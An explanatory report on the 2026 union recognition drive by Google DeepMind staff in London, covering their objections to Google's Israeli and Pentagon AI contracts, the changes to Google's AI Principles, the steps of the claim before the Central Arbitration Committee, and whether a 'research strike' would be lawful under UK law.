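# The union drive at Google DeepMind in London over military contracts

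## What do the staff object to, and how does Google defend it?

Staff at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, are seeking recognition for a trade union, largely in protest at Google's sale of AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Recognition means that an employer agrees to bargain with a union on behalf of a group of workers. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a general union, applied for it on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such claims in Great Britain, according to the WIRED report on which Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) is based. The ballot that staff want had not taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said it would cover 1,200 staff, compared with WIRED's figure of about 1,000.

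### The sale to Google in 2014

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million, after a bidding war that also involved Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and let Hassabis keep the headquarters in London, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. The lab now builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products. Hassabis was chief executive until August 2026, when he became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

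The dispute stems from a promise made when Google bought DeepMind. Hassabis got Google to pledge that it would never put DeepMind's AI to military or weapons use, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview for TIME magazine. When Perrigo told Hassabis that he had signed a contract with this term, Hassabis answered without disputing it, which is decent evidence that some such promise existed. But Google has not published the contract, so we don't know its exact scope or whether it allowed Google to drop the promise later. In an essay for Transformer, Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the lab over its Pentagon work, quotes a similar early assurance that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the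 making, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition of the sale. According to a timeline that the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch posted in 2026, the board held one informal meeting in 2015, and the company then in effect abandoned it. Kirsch also quotes Hassabis's later view that "safety isn't about governance structures", and that the effort once spent negotiating safeguards was better spent building trust with Google. The staff who now want a union broadly disagree.

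### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and its business decisions, and it named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, although where the risk was "material" Google would go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it;
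- weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The same post said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Principles covered all of Google, but they restricted military work less than the 2014 promise did. They ruled out weapons and some surveillance, while the promise, as Perrigo reports it, barred any military use of DeepMind's technology.

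On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced a revision in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that also covered Google's annual report on the subject. The revision replaced the 2018 list of exclusions with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention weapons or surveillance, or that Google had once ruled out any uses of AI. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks since 2018, and that there was a global competition for AI leadership. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, adding that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among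 other things, "supports national security".

Hassabis has maintained since then that nothing of substance changed. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In April 2025 he told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

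| Subject | Post of 2018 | Post of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ruled out | No mention |
| Surveillance | Ruled out where it violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Work to "stay consistent with" them |
| Benefits against risks | A test for technology with a material risk of harm | A test for all specific work |
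| General-purpose or custom work | One factor in judging likely uses | One factor in judging an engagement |

Hassabis is right about the lower three rows, since Google already had the weighing test and the distinction between general tools and custom work in 2018. The upper two rows contradict him. In 2018 Google ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Deleting that absolute bar and keeping the balancing test is a change of principle on any ordinary reading. Hassabis partly conceded this in the same answer to Perrigo, when he said that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. Google did say in the 2018 post that it would be willing to adapt as it learned, and it never said that the list was permanent.

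### Project Nimbus

Israel's government signed Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon in 2021. The companies supply Israeli public bodies with processing power, storage and software, including AI tools. Israeli finance ministry officials said at the time that the terms prevent the companies from shutting off service under boycott pressure and from refusing it to particular parts of the government. If that is accurate, Google has much less freedom than an ordinary supplier to drop a customer whose conduct it dislikes.

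Google says publicly that Nimbus covers work that Israeli ministries run on its commercial cloud under its normal terms of use, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. Several reports are hard to reconcile with this. TIME reported in August 2024 that Google's cloud business had contracts to sell its services, including AI developed inside DeepMind, to several governments and militaries, and Perrigo names Israel's military among the customers. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers.

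How the military uses those tools is much less certain. In May 2024 around 200 people, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. The letter linked to reports that Israel's forces were using AI for surveillance and targeting, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, but that does not show the AI was Google's. A whistleblower in customer support at Google Cloud alleged more specifically that the Israeli military had used Gemini to analyse drone footage. This is one person's allegation, which Google disputes, and even if true it does not establish what became of the analysis or whether any strike relied on it. An anonymous DeepMind employee, writing for ZNetwork, nevertheless treats it as confirmation that the lab's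 work served directly in what the employee calls the Gaza genocide.

Google signed Nimbus while the 2018 exclusions were in force and held that the two were compatible. The staff who wrote in 2024 disagreed. So restoring the old wording, one of the union's demands, would not end Nimbus unless someone other than Google's management interpreted it.

### The Pentagon deal

In April 2026 Google amended an existing contract with the US Department of Defense to let the military use its AI for classified work. A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson confirmed the agreement in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Setty's *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced it on 1 May alongside deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and others. The published details of the Google deal's wording, however, come from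 one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Most other coverage, including Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), repeats that account, though a source separately confirmed the central permission, "all lawful use", for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The Information reports that the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Classified networks are used for mission planning and weapons targeting, among many other things. The parties also agree in the contract that, unless humans have "appropriate" oversight and control, the military "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, which includes letting it choose targets.

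This limit is probably not binding. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" would create a duty, and the reported text doesn't define "appropriate". The agreement also gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government. It requires Google to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks, so the technical limits are negotiable too. OpenAI, which has a similar agreement, says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios. Turner, who was still at the lab when Google signed, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The word "domestic" also excludes surveillance of people outside the United States, which leaves a further gap for a workforce in London.

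In Google's defense, "lawful" is a real constraint, whatever one thinks of the government's lawyers, and the Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The full contract may also contain stronger terms than those that leaked, though Google has not pointed to any. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, assured staff in a memo that the company shares the consensus against both uses without human oversight, but did not explain which safeguards apply or how Google would check compliance on a classified network, according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*.

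### Google's case and the staff's case

Google's case for military work begins with geopolitics. Hassabis told Perrigo that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted any more, and that in fields where the lab is the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, helping governments is "actually a moral duty". He has also said he still opposes lethal autonomous weapons. Plenty of people who dislike war would accept his argument for the examples he gives, but those examples are defensive, and the permission Google gave the Pentagon a year later covers every lawful purpose.

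Google also plays down how much its own participation matters. In a statement in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that serve national security. It told Reuters that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support that work. Hassabis had already pointed out in 2025 that capable models, some of them free to download, were everywhere. If the Pentagon can get much the same thing from OpenAI or xAI, Google would lose a contract by refusing but change little on the battlefield.

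The staff answer with the example of Anthropic, a rival lab that refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The employee in ZNetwork argues that a company as profitable as Google could offer the same assurances, and that the contracts are "far from an economic necessity". Anthropic showed that a lab can refuse, but the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Google still turns down some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware cites. That suggests the balancing test has some effect when Google would have to build a weapon itself.

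Google and its staff disagree most about general-purpose models. Google finds a sale easier to justify when the customer is buying a widely available product rather than a custom weapon, but the staff think this makes matters worse. As a ZNetwork article points out, a model trained for ordinary purposes can do military work that its builders never intended, so an engineer can contribute to a war without agreeing to it or knowing about it. I find no answer to this in Google's public statements, which address what the company may sell but not what its employees have consented to build.

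Sofia Liguori joined the lab in 2023, when the 2018 exclusions still stood, and told Biddle that it had been "a dream company". Liguori worked on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids, but then learned about Nimbus, went on a mix of sick leave and holiday the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, and resigned in October 2026. The ZNetwork author says that many colleagues also joined because they believed in the lab's stated mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

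It is not known how many of the staff share these objections. The most detailed statements come from people who have resigned or who speak anonymously, and Google says it has listened to employees who oppose a union as well as those who want one. The organisers' motives also vary. One told Steinhorn that the main worry was AI's usefulness to authoritarian governments in general, including the American one. The union wants individuals to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. This would protect an engineer whom Google assigned to a military project, but it would do less for a researcher who improves Gemini for everyone, because they have no military project to refuse.

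## How did the drive go from a news report to a claim for a ballot?

Before the union drive at DeepMind, there were two separate campaigns at Google in Britain, a staff protest about military contracts and a union campaign about layoffs and pay.

### The letter of 2024 and the older union campaign

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to drop its military contracts. They wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" hurt the lab's standing as a leader in ethical AI and went against its mission statement and AI Principles, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025). The Principles still excluded weapons then, so the staff were asking Google to follow its own published rules as they read them. Some of them met management, which reportedly refused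 their requests. The letter did not oblige Google to negotiate, and the matter went no further.

Unite and the CWU were meanwhile trying to win recognition at Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* is undated, but the organisers wrote it after what they call the "mass layoffs of 2023". Their other grievances were repeated reorganisations, pay, the disciplinary and grievance procedures, and GRAD, Google's appraisal system. They asked staff to sign a petition for collective bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, because they needed to show the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) that most workers wanted a union. They did not mention AI, Israel or the military.

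The DeepMind drive took up the letter's cause and organized as the older campaign had, with the same two unions and the same three subjects for bargaining. The older campaign's grievances probably mattered less to staff at DeepMind, which Steinhorn says has had no layoffs in years.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 26 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the CWU. The newspaper got the number from people close to the effort and spoke to three employees taking part, none of whom gave their names, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

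The "about 300" were people who wanted to join, and it isn't clear how many already had. Organisers also have a reason to estimate generously. Still, the number is plausible for a lab where around 200 people had signed a letter a year earlier.

The three employees said that reports of Google's dealings with Israel had caused "disquiet". Staff were also unhappy that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance that February, and five people had recently resigned, reportedly over the Israeli cloud contract and the new Principles. One engineer told the newspaper that staff were "putting two and two together" and thought Israel was using their technology in Gaza. The evidence was indirect, since it was unclear whether Israel's forces had bought their targeting software or written it themselves.

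Google replied that it had always developed AI responsibly and that it encouraged open dialogue with all employees. It added that "Googlers have long been part of employee representative groups, works councils and unions." This is true, but anyone in Britain can join a union without their employer's consent, and Google doesn't have to bargain with a union just because some of its employees are members. Google had not recognised a union at DeepMind or anywhere else in its UK business.

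### An earlier application to the CAC

Unite and the CWU had already made a claim involving Google before the DeepMind claim of November 2026. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), a web page published on 21 November 2025, lists their joint application concerning Google UK Limited. Despite its title, the page gives no outcome, and it does not define the bargaining unit, the group of workers for whom the unions wanted to bargain.

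This application may have had little to do with DeepMind. It fits the older campaign, whose organisers had said they were collecting signatures to show the CAC. Their FAQ also refers to "bargaining units" in the plural, so they may have applied for only one part of the company. The employer's name doesn't show whether the application covered DeepMind, because the unions also wrote to Google UK in 2026, when they sought recognition for DeepMind.

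The application had not produced a recognised union by 5 May 2026, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had one, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The unions may have withdrawn the application, the CAC may have turned it down, or the case may still have been open. Most coverage of the events of May 2026 leaves out the application, which makes the DeepMind request look more like a fresh start than it was.

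### The vote in spring 2026

DeepMind staff who belonged to the CWU's technology branch, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), voted in spring 2026 to ask Google for voluntary recognition, with 98% in favour. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), a press release of 20 May, dates the vote to "earlier this month". Carroll's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026) puts it in April. The unions wrote to Google on 5 May, so the vote came before then.

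The exact date of the vote would help show how far it was a response to the Pentagon deal, which Google concluded in the last days of April. If members voted earlier that month, some or all of them did so before they knew about the deal. The organising had been under way for at least a year, so the deal can't have started the drive, though it may have brought in more members.

Many reports made the vote sound much bigger than it was. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reported that "the UK staff" had voted to unionise. Only CWU members had voted, and Nolan notes that there had been no vote among DeepMind employees in general. Google said that "at this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionise." Google and the CWU are both right, because Google was referring to a vote of all employees and the CWU to the vote of its members.

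The 98% is therefore weak evidence of what the whole workforce thinks. People who have already joined a union will nearly always want their employer to recognise it. The CWU release also gives no turnout and no membership figure, so the percentage could represent a hundred people or several hundred. The numbers that appear in coverage of the drive count quite different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
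|---|---|---|
| About 200 | DeepMind employees who signed the letter of May 2024 | The Jewish Chronicle |
| About 300 | London staff said to be seeking to join the CWU in April 2025 | The Jewish Chronicle, citing the Financial Times |
| 98% | Share of the vote among CWU members at DeepMind in spring 2026 | CWU |
| About 1,000 | London staff for whom the unions would bargain, members or not | Nolan |
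| 1,200 | The same group, as estimated in December 2026 | Steinhorn |

### The letter of 5 May and the demands

John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, asking Google to recognise the CWU and Unite, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*. The letter gave Google ten working days to agree or take another step, such as accepting mediated negotiations, before the unions would start a formal legal process. "I hope that recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary," Chadfield wrote, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. He was blunter in public, saying staff were in a strong position to demand that Google "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

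The staff behind the bid had four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the 2018 commitments on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right of moral refusal for individual employees.

The unions did not formally ask to bargain over any of these. Their request covered pay, hours and holidays, according to Newswav's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, which adds, without naming a source, that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside collective bargaining. The difference between the campaign's public aims and its formal request wasn't necessarily meant to mislead. Unite and the CWU had already named pay, hours and holidays in the older campaign, and the organisers hoped that a recognised union would give them influence well beyond those subjects.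 One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage through a role in Google's ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

The CWU release of 20 May mentions the abandoned commitments, the ethics body and the right of refusal, but not an end to all military use. This omission is weak evidence that the demand had been dropped, because Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), which carries a report from the news agency AFP on the same day, still lists it with the others.

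Organisers also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Nolan reports, citing the CWU, that these were part of the campaign. Computer Weekly says only that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them, and a software developer at the lab told The National that "we would discuss" one if Google ignored the union in negotiations. The strikes were probably only under consideration. As late as December, Liguori, who had taken part in the organising before resigning, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

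The same developer said staff had turned to a union because hundreds of employees had signed petitions and people had raised the contracts at company meetings, but they got "non-answers that the corporate comms team had come up with". Another anonymous employee told Computer Weekly that leaders had repeatedly said the lab's work was used only for administrative purposes, but objected that even administrative help made what the employee called genocide cheaper and more efficient. On that view, no assurance about how Israel uses the technology would be enough, and the contract would have to end.

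### Google's refusal and the Acas talks

DeepMind's senior leadership rejected the request in a letter to Chadfield on 19 May, according to the CWU. That was the tenth working day after the unions' letter and the last day Google had to reply. The company confirmed the decision the next day in a statement to Reuters (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). A spokesperson said it had declined voluntary recognition "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but had offered to meet the unions through Acas, the state-funded service that conciliates between employers and unions.

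The two sides presented this differently. The CWU announced that workers would "enter recognition talks with management", called this a historic first and did not mention the refusal until the fourth paragraph. Google stated the refusal first and described the offer of talks as "a standard next step". Google's description seems more accurate. Under the British rules that Muvija M sets out, an employer's offer to negotiate starts a period of 20 working days, which the parties can extend by agreement, and the unions can go to the CAC if the talks fail. Google therefore conceded little by offering to talk, and it delayed a process that could force it to recognise the unions. But it did agree to discuss recognition when it could have refused outright.

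Google's stated reason was that it values the "constructive and direct dialogue" it already has with employees. Large technology companies commonly say this, while workers' rights groups accuse them of discouraging unions. The DeepMind staff had already had direct dialogue, including meetings with management after the 2024 letter, and complained that it changed nothing. Google could fairly reply that listening to employees does not mean agreeing with them. It could also reply that the union had not published its membership at the lab and had yet to show that it spoke for 1,000 people, which a ballot would test.

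The CWU expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot "in the coming months", and Newswav expected one later in the year. Without an extension, the 20 working days would have run out in mid-June. The unions did not go to the CAC until 12 November, about five months later. They may have agreed with Google to keep talking or used the summer to recruit, but neither side appears to have published an account of the talks.

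### The November claim and the position in December

The unions had asked Google for recognition, and by applying to the CAC they asked a public body to impose it, but they had not won it. Google agreed that month to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, as *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 November. That agreement did not amount to recognition of Prospect or any other union.

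The unions sought to represent only a small part of Google's British workforce. Google has about 7,000 employees in the UK, according to Muvija M, so a group of 1,000 to 1,200 is roughly one in six. The smaller group probably helps the unions, because DeepMind staff feel strongly about military work and a majority there should be easier to reach than one across sales, cloud and engineering staff. But a win would leave most of Google's UK staff without a recognised union, including people who sell or run the cloud services that the DeepMind staff object to.

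On 1 December Steinhorn described the vote as "upcoming" but gave no date. No CAC decision on the November claim had been reported by then, so the ballot is better described as expected than scheduled. Steinhorn's account relies mainly on Liguori and on two current employees who support the union and spoke anonymously. The two employees hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote and that most of those will vote in favour. Their hope would be met if just over 600 staff voted and just over 300 of them backed the union. About 300 people were reportedly seeking to join the CWU in April 2025.

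The organisers have avoided having a public leader, partly in imitation of the Serbian student movement, which kept its members anonymous. They also have a more practical reason to stay anonymous. Liguori disclosed that DeepMind's contract bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. Their anonymity is therefore reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from telling how representative they are.

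The employees' account of Google's conduct since May is one-sided for the same reason. They say management first tried to put staff off by arguing that unions were undemocratic, and has been "timid" about opposing the drive since Liguori's criticisms became public. They say it now argues that the law doesn't let them bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. They also think they have to act soon, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too. Their scarce skills are their main leverage for now, and they want to use it to get the right of moral refusal written into a collective agreement.

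## What could a recognised union make Google do?

A recognised union could make Google negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but couldn't force it to agree to anything. Google would not have to discuss who buys its AI. So if Unite and the CWU win recognition, any change to military work will depend on Google making concessions, either by choice or under pressure from staff.

### The route to recognition

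Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 sets out how a union can get recognition from an unwilling employer:

1. Request: the union writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to bargain for. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and the union needs a certificate showing that it is independent of employers.
2. Reply: the employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks.
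3. Talks: an offer opens a period of 20 working days, which the two sides can extend.
4. Acceptance: if the employer refuses or the talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC, which checks mainly whether enough of the workers are already members.
5. Bargaining unit: the two sides try to agree which workers the union would bargain for, and the CAC decides if they can't.
6. Ballot: an independent person runs a secret vote of everyone in the unit. If most of them are already union members, the CAC normally grants recognition without a vote.
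7. Declaration: the CAC declares the union recognised if most of those voting support it. A union that loses can't apply again for substantially the same group for three years.
8. Method: the two sides have 30 working days to agree how they will bargain. If they fail, either can ask the CAC for help, and after at least 20 more working days the CAC imposes a method.

The DeepMind claim reached the CAC after talks with Google. According to Bot Mutiny, Chadfield said Google had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had "acted in good faith from the outset".

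The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this route easier. According to the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), since 6 April 2026 a union has not had to show that most of the workers are likely to support recognition, so it no longer needs a petition. It also now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast to win a ballot. Previously, at least 40% of everyone in the unit also had to vote in favour.

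The membership threshold has not changed. At least 10% of the proposed unit must belong to the union, which means 120 people in a unit of 1,200. Ministers can now lower this to as little as 2%, or 24 people, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the 10% rule stays until they have consulted and made regulations. The DeepMind unions can probably meet the 10% threshold, because they would have enough members if only half of the roughly 300 people reportedly seeking to join in April 2025 had done so.

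The unions' 2025 application concerning Google UK could block a new claim, but only if the CAC accepted that application and it covered much the same people. The CAC can't take another claim from the same unions for substantially the same group within three years of accepting the first.

Google is more likely to contest the bargaining unit. WIRED describes it as staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn refers to the whole London office, so it isn't clear from public accounts which staff even the union's supporters want it to cover. A wider unit would need more votes and would probably bring in people who care less about military work. The CAC decided the unit in 13 cases in the year to March 2026 and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). Such disputes take time. UTAW's claim for British staff of the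 Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went to the CAC after the two sides failed to agree on "management representation". The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

The CAC often grants recognition without a ballot. In the same year it did so in 16 cases and held 11 ballots. The DeepMind unions asked for a ballot, which suggests that they had not signed up a majority, which would be 601 people in a unit of 1,200.

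The change to the voting rule could matter a great deal to them. These are the votes they would need in a unit of 1,200:

| Votes cast | Votes in favour needed under the old rule | Votes in favour needed since 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Impossible to win | 201 |
| 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 900 | 480 | 451 |
| 1,200 | 601 | 601 |

If 600 people voted, the old rule would have required 480 of them, or 80%, to vote in favour. The unions would now need 301, about a quarter of the 1,200-person unit. The old rule made a difference only when turnout was below about 80%, when it treated people who didn't vote much like people who voted no. The new rule also has a drawback for the unions, because Google would have to accept a win with 301 votes but could fairly question how well the union represents all 1,200 people.

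Google can campaign against recognition, but it can't dismiss or threaten staff to influence the vote, or pay them to vote a particular way. If an employer defies the CAC's orders on these matters, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Further changes that were due later in 2026 may cover the DeepMind claim. They would give unions access to staff as soon as the CAC accepts a claim, and fix the size of the unit on the day the claim arrives, so that an employer can't dilute the membership by hiring. Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, a summary by a law firm that acts for unions, adds that people hired after that day would have no vote.

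### What Google would have to negotiate

A bargaining method is a procedure for holding negotiations. If the CAC imposes one, the method has the force of a contract, and the only remedy for a breach is a court order to comply. A judge could therefore make Google follow the procedure, but couldn't make it raise pay. The CAC rarely has to impose a method. It imposed none in the year to March 2026 and one in the year before.

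The law can force Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree before the union could negotiate over military contracts, an independent ethics body or a right of moral refusal. A recognised union also has a right to information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects for which it is recognised, so it might get salary data but not the text of the Pentagon deal.

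Google named the same three subjects when it refused voluntary recognition in May, and the employees who spoke to Steinhorn say it still relies on this limit. The law can't compel Google to bargain about anything else, but an employer and a union can agree to bargain about whatever they like. Google has not published its argument, so we don't know whether it is saying that the law doesn't require wider bargaining or wrongly claiming that the law forbids it.

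The simplest way past the limit is a voluntary agreement, which Google and the unions can reach at any point, even after the unions have applied to the CAC. Other employers and unions reached agreements after applications in 19 cases in the year to March 2026, sometimes with help from Acas. By signing one, Google would avoid a public ballot campaign about Gaza and the Pentagon and have more say over which staff the agreement covered. But if Google mainly wants to keep the unions out of decisions about customers, it may prefer to lose a ballot, because imposed recognition would limit bargaining to three subjects and a voluntary agreement might not.

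The unions could probably get the right of moral refusal into such an agreement more easily than their other demands, because they can frame it as a term of employment. Researchers' contracts might entitle them to decline work on systems built for targeting or surveillance. Google could accept such a clause without giving up any customer, as long as enough other people were willing to do the work. But the clause would do little for people who work on Gemini.

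Calling it a term of employment would not make it a matter of pay, hours or holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss it. The wording would matter more if staff went on strike.

### Would a research strike be lawful?

Strikers usually break their employment contracts, and their employer can ordinarily sue the union that called the strike. The 1992 Act protects the union only if there is a trade dispute, meaning a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters on a statutory list. The list includes terms and conditions of employment, dismissals, the allocation of work, discipline and union recognition. It covers much more than the three subjects of imposed bargaining, so staff can lawfully strike over some things that Google has no duty to negotiate.

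The closest precedent is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1977. Union members at the BBC threatened not to transmit the Cup Final to a satellite over the Indian Ocean, because viewers in South Africa could receive it and the union opposed apartheid. The court held that this was not a trade dispute, because the union objected to who would watch the broadcast and had not asked the BBC to change anyone's terms of employment.

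Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the union could have asked for a contract clause exempting its members from work on broadcasts that people could watch in South Africa. If the BBC had refused to include the clause or to negotiate about it, he said, "that might be a trade dispute". He also read "terms and conditions" broadly, to include unwritten understandings that both sides follow in practice.

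DeepMind staff who stopped work on Gemini to make Google leave Project Nimbus would be in much the same position as the BBC staff. They would be objecting to a customer, and a court would probably find no trade dispute. If they first asked for a right to refuse military projects and Google turned them down, their situation would be close to Lord Denning's example.

That would still be a risky basis for a strike. Lord Denning said only that such a demand "might" create a trade dispute, and nobody had actually made the demand. In 1977 a dispute only had to be "connected with" terms and conditions, but Parliament tightened the test in 1982, so a dispute must now relate "wholly or mainly" to them. In *Universe Tankships*, a later House of Lords case about a union's boycott of a ship, Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated grievance into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer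 write terms about it into employment contracts.

A more recent case helps the staff. In 2003 the House of Lords held that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil were in a trade dispute, because they and their employer disagreed about what work it could require of them. DeepMind staff could describe their dispute in the same way. Google could answer that a disruptive pupil directly affects a teacher's working conditions, while a military customer does not change a researcher's.

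The campaign's own publicity could also count against the unions. They have said repeatedly that they want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, and Google's lawyers could cite this as evidence that a conscience clause was a pretext. The unions would have a better case if they made the demand early, worded it precisely and would clearly settle for it. The same demand can therefore have a different status in bargaining and in a strike:

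| Subject | Must a recognised union's employer bargain over it? | Could it support a lawful strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, hours and holidays | Yes | Yes |
| Right of moral refusal | No | Arguably, if Google refuses a contract clause |
| Independent ethics body | No | Probably not |
| End to military contracts | No | Probably not |

Staff could also strike to get recognition itself, and the union doesn't need recognition before it calls a strike on any of these subjects.

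The union would, however, need to hold a separate ballot of the members it wants to call out on strike. According to Osborne Clarke, most of those voting must support the strike and at least half of those entitled to vote must take part. If the union balloted 300 members, at least 150 would have to vote, and if exactly 150 did, 76 votes in favour would be enough. The government plans to drop the turnout rule after it has assessed the effect of electronic voting. The union must give Google at least seven days' notice of the ballot and ten days' notice of the strike, and the result is valid for 12 months. Staff who join a lawful official strike have had stronger protection against dismissal since February 2026. Researchers who quietly held back their work without a ballot would not have that protection.

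### The Apple ballot and the Prospect agreement

The CWU has already lost one ballot at a large technology company under this procedure. It applied in May 2025 for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, after Apple declined a voluntary request and the two sides met through Acas. DeepMind's management and the unions also met through Acas a year later. In the Apple case, a CAC official compared the company's list of staff with the union's list of members, without showing either side the other's list, and found that 39 of the 78 workers in the proposed unit were members, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2025). A similar check at DeepMind would let the organisers prove how many members they have without giving Google any names.

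The ballot took place ten months later, in March 2026. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that all 88 eligible workers voted, 17 for recognition and 71 against. The 17 votes were less than half the union's earlier membership, though some members may have left by then, and the final unit was wider than the one the union had proposed. Apple had argued before the ballot that some people joined the union for reasons other than wanting recognition, such as representation at disciplinary hearings, and the result fits that explanation. The CAC rejected the CWU's complaints of unfair practices by Apple during the ballot.

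The Cambridge case shows that union membership does not guarantee support in a ballot, although shop workers there are a poor guide to how AI researchers in London will vote, especially when military work is the main issue. It also shows how long a contested claim can take. The CAC dealt with arguments over the bargaining unit, the union's access to staff and the conduct of the ballot, and issued its final decision on 1 June 2026, more than a year after the application. At that pace the DeepMind claim would end in late November 2027.

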